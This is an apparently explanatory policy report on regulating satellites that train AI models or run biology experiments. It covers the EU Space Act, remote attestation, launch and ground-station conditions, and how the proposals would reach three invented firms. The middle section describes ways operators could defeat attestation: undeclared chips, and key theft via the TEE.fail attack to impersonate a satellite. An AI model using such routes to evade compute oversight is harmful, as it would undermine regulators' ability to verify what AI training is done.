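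The European Parliament's industry committee backed the act in November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* (2026). Member states had not settled how to treat foreign operators or when to accept another country's rules as equivalent, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)* (2026). Equivalence would be difficult for the United States because it has no general mission license for the EU to recognize.

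### Monitors inside the computers

In his JURIST commentary, Sharma calls for "functional neutrality", or rules that depend on what a system does rather than where it is. Most AI laws already work this way, so the harder problem is checking compliance. Sharma wants international law to require "Agentic Compliance", in which monitoring programs built into a satellite's hardware would prove in real time that it was obeying Earth's privacy laws.

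Remote attestation is the most developed technique for this kind of proof. In a typical system:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and vouches for the matching public key.
2. The chip calculates a short fingerprint of the software when it loads.
3. An inspector sends the chip a random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old answer.
4. The chip signs the fingerprint and the number with its secret key.
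5. The inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved programs.

This works over a data link, so an inspector in Brussels can check a chip in orbit as easily as a chip in Dublin. But the fingerprint doesn't reveal the program's purpose, because the same program can train a model on poems or on virus genomes. The chip could also fingerprint the model, but training constantly changes the model's numbers, and changing even one gives a completely different fingerprint. An inspector would need an approved program that kept a trustworthy record of the data and computing it used.

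Attestation also covers only the chips that an inspector knows about. An operator could declare 900 chips and use another 100 in secret, so inspectors would have to compare its declaration with sales records and what went into the rocket.

A dishonest operator might also steal the keys. In 2025 university researchers demonstrated an attack, TEE.fail, that could extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD processors using physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment. That equipment is hard to attach in orbit, but the operator may have the hardware for months before launch. It could copy a key then and later use a computer on the ground to impersonate the satellite. Inspectors would want to watch the final assembly or seal the machines.

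Sharma's monitoring would be even harder, because privacy law often depends on facts outside the computer. A program can confirm that a file is encrypted and record that the satellite deleted it, but it can't verify that a customer freely consented to the file's use or that nobody kept a copy on the ground.

A country could require attestation of its own companies without a world treaty, and customers could require it by contract. National Law Review advises customers to replace their right to visit the hardware with remote attestation. It also warns of "compliance theater", in which a company writes impressive policies that no regulator could verify. Attestation could add to this problem if officials accepted a valid signature and stopped asking what the computers were for.

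Sharma also proposes that the United Nations designate certain orbits as "International Data Commons", which no single country or company could control. The major space powers would have to give up some of their freedom of action there. SpaceX already has American approval for a range of orbits, so the United States would be unlikely to agree.

### An equivalent of port inspections

Port state control has no equivalent for satellites, which never come into port, but governments could attach conditions to the launches, frequencies and ground stations that satellite operators continue to need.

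Viasat's *Market Access for Satellite Services in the New Space Age* (2026) comes closest to proposing this. The satellite company urges countries to set their own terms when they license a gateway station, approve customers' equipment or permit a satellite system to serve their territory. It urges them not to rely on the government that licensed the satellites or on the International Telecommunication Union, which records claims to frequencies but can't enforce its rules. Viasat suggests that operators report on their compliance every six months, get consent before changing their systems, and stop serving the country if they cause interference.

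Most of Viasat's conditions concern radio interference, and several would burden competitors that have much larger constellations. But Viasat's advice has a precedent, since the FCC already requires foreign satellite systems that serve Americans to meet American requirements. Ali likewise draws on Pakistan's emerging rules for foreign satellite broadband.

European regulators may go further. Inside Global Tech's *A Single EU Authorisation for Satellite Spectrum* (2026) describes proposed conditions for a band of frequencies used by mobile satellite services. All traffic to or from EU users would have to "land" in the EU, which would keep it within reach of European legal orders.

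None of Viasat, Ali, Yaffe and Sharma proposes a full counterpart to port state control for computing. The idea is an inference from the shipping record, but countries could build it from powers they already have. A group of countries could agree on common conditions for operators that use their ground stations or sell to their residents. An operator with enough computing power to train a regulated model would have to disclose who controls it, answer attestation requests and let officials test its models remotely. The countries would share results and check operators from poorly performing registries more often. They could enforce the conditions by suspending a ground station's license, much as port states detain ships.

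Launches could provide regular chances for inspection, as port calls do for ships, because an operator has to keep replacing its satellites. The launching country could examine the operator's record before approving the next batch. This might work against a company that sold nothing abroad, as long as it could not launch elsewhere with less scrutiny.

The arrangement would have the same weaknesses as closing ground stations, since an operator could use lasers to route data around the group, or send down a single file and be done. Traffic is also usually encrypted, so inspectors would learn much less from inspecting a ground station than from searching a ship's hold.

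Governments could also abuse these powers. In 2025, according to Viasat, 52 countries called for measures including consultation and consent before satellite services began in a country. A government could use a right of consent to demand a safety test, but also to block foreign news or protect a local telephone company.

Biological work would be easier to control in this way, because inspectors could examine the equipment before launch and the capsule after landing. A launching country could ask for a list of organisms and proof of ethics approval for human experiments, whoever paid for them. It would still need random physical checks, since nobody who approved Beresheet's flight seems to have known that it carried tardigrades.

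### The case against acting early

The Office of Space Commerce argues that detailed rules would be impractical now, because some activities have established practices while nobody has yet tried others. It prefers to learn from the first applications and adjust. At the July hearing, Babin worried that even the voluntary process might impose "unnecessary or burdensome requirements", as SpacePolicyOnline reported. Swope (2026), in *Does the Space Commerce Certification Create or Reduce Red Tape?*, warns that a certificate meant to reduce companies' uncertainty may increase it.

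The American government has similar objections to the EU Space Act. It asked the EU to follow internationally agreed guidelines instead of creating its own standards, and warned that heavy requirements could harm cooperation between governments, according to The Journal of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Faces Legal Questions, U.S. Pushback*. *US Sends Team to Challenge Proposed EU Space Act Over Extraterritorial Reach* (Faleti, 2026) reports that American officials have since challenged the act's reach beyond Europe and its proposed reciprocity requirements.

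The worry about harmless work is reasonable, because a rule for every computer in orbit would cover even a small satellite that sorts its own photographs of clouds. Governments could avoid this by regulating only operators whose total computing power exceeds a threshold, as SB 53 sets a threshold for training. For biology, they could exempt routine crystal growing and focus on work with human subjects and dangerous organisms.

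Whether strict rules would drive companies away depends on what makes the rules apply. A rule that applies to companies incorporated in a country is easy to escape, one that applies to launches is harder, and one that applies to sales is hardest. A launch rule would be hard to avoid while few countries had suitable rockets, but it would give other countries a reason to offer launches on easier terms. As Schaefer warned, companies can also go abroad because they have no way to get a license at home.

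Regulators would learn more by waiting, but they have to make some decisions before launch. Chips that support attestation are hard to add to a satellite once it is in orbit, and the satellite may operate for five years. A sensible compromise would be to require these chips in large constellations early and decide later what inspectors may ask.

### What would reach the three firms

Of the three invented firms, Dalby already falls under American and European law, so closer checks would matter more than new jurisdiction. Dalby Overseas depends on Florida launches and Western customers, which gives governments several ways to reach it. Tolman has almost no ties to countries with strict rules. In the table, a proposal catches a firm if it would give a government with strict rules a new way to examine or restrict the firm's work in orbit.

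| Proposal | Dalby | Dalby Overseas | Tolman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine link for registration | No, because it already has one | Yes, if incorporation alone is not enough | No, because its link is real |
| Conflict rules based on users' location | Little change | Partly, for customers' data but not for training | No, because it has no customers abroad |
| Digital flag state | Little change, because it already has an American registry | No, and it might gain freedom | No |
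| Mandatory American mission authorization | Yes | Yes, if the law covers foreign subsidiaries | No |
| EU Article 23a | Partly, if AI answers count as space-based data | Partly, on the same condition | No, because it sells nothing in the EU |
| Attestation or built-in monitors | Yes, if American law requires them | Yes, if the law covers subsidiaries or launches | Only if its chip supplier or launching country insists |
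| Launch conditions | Yes | Yes, because it launches from Florida | Only if its launching country takes part |
| Spectrum and ground-station conditions | Yes | Yes, where it needs foreign licenses | No, if it uses only its own country's frequencies and stations |
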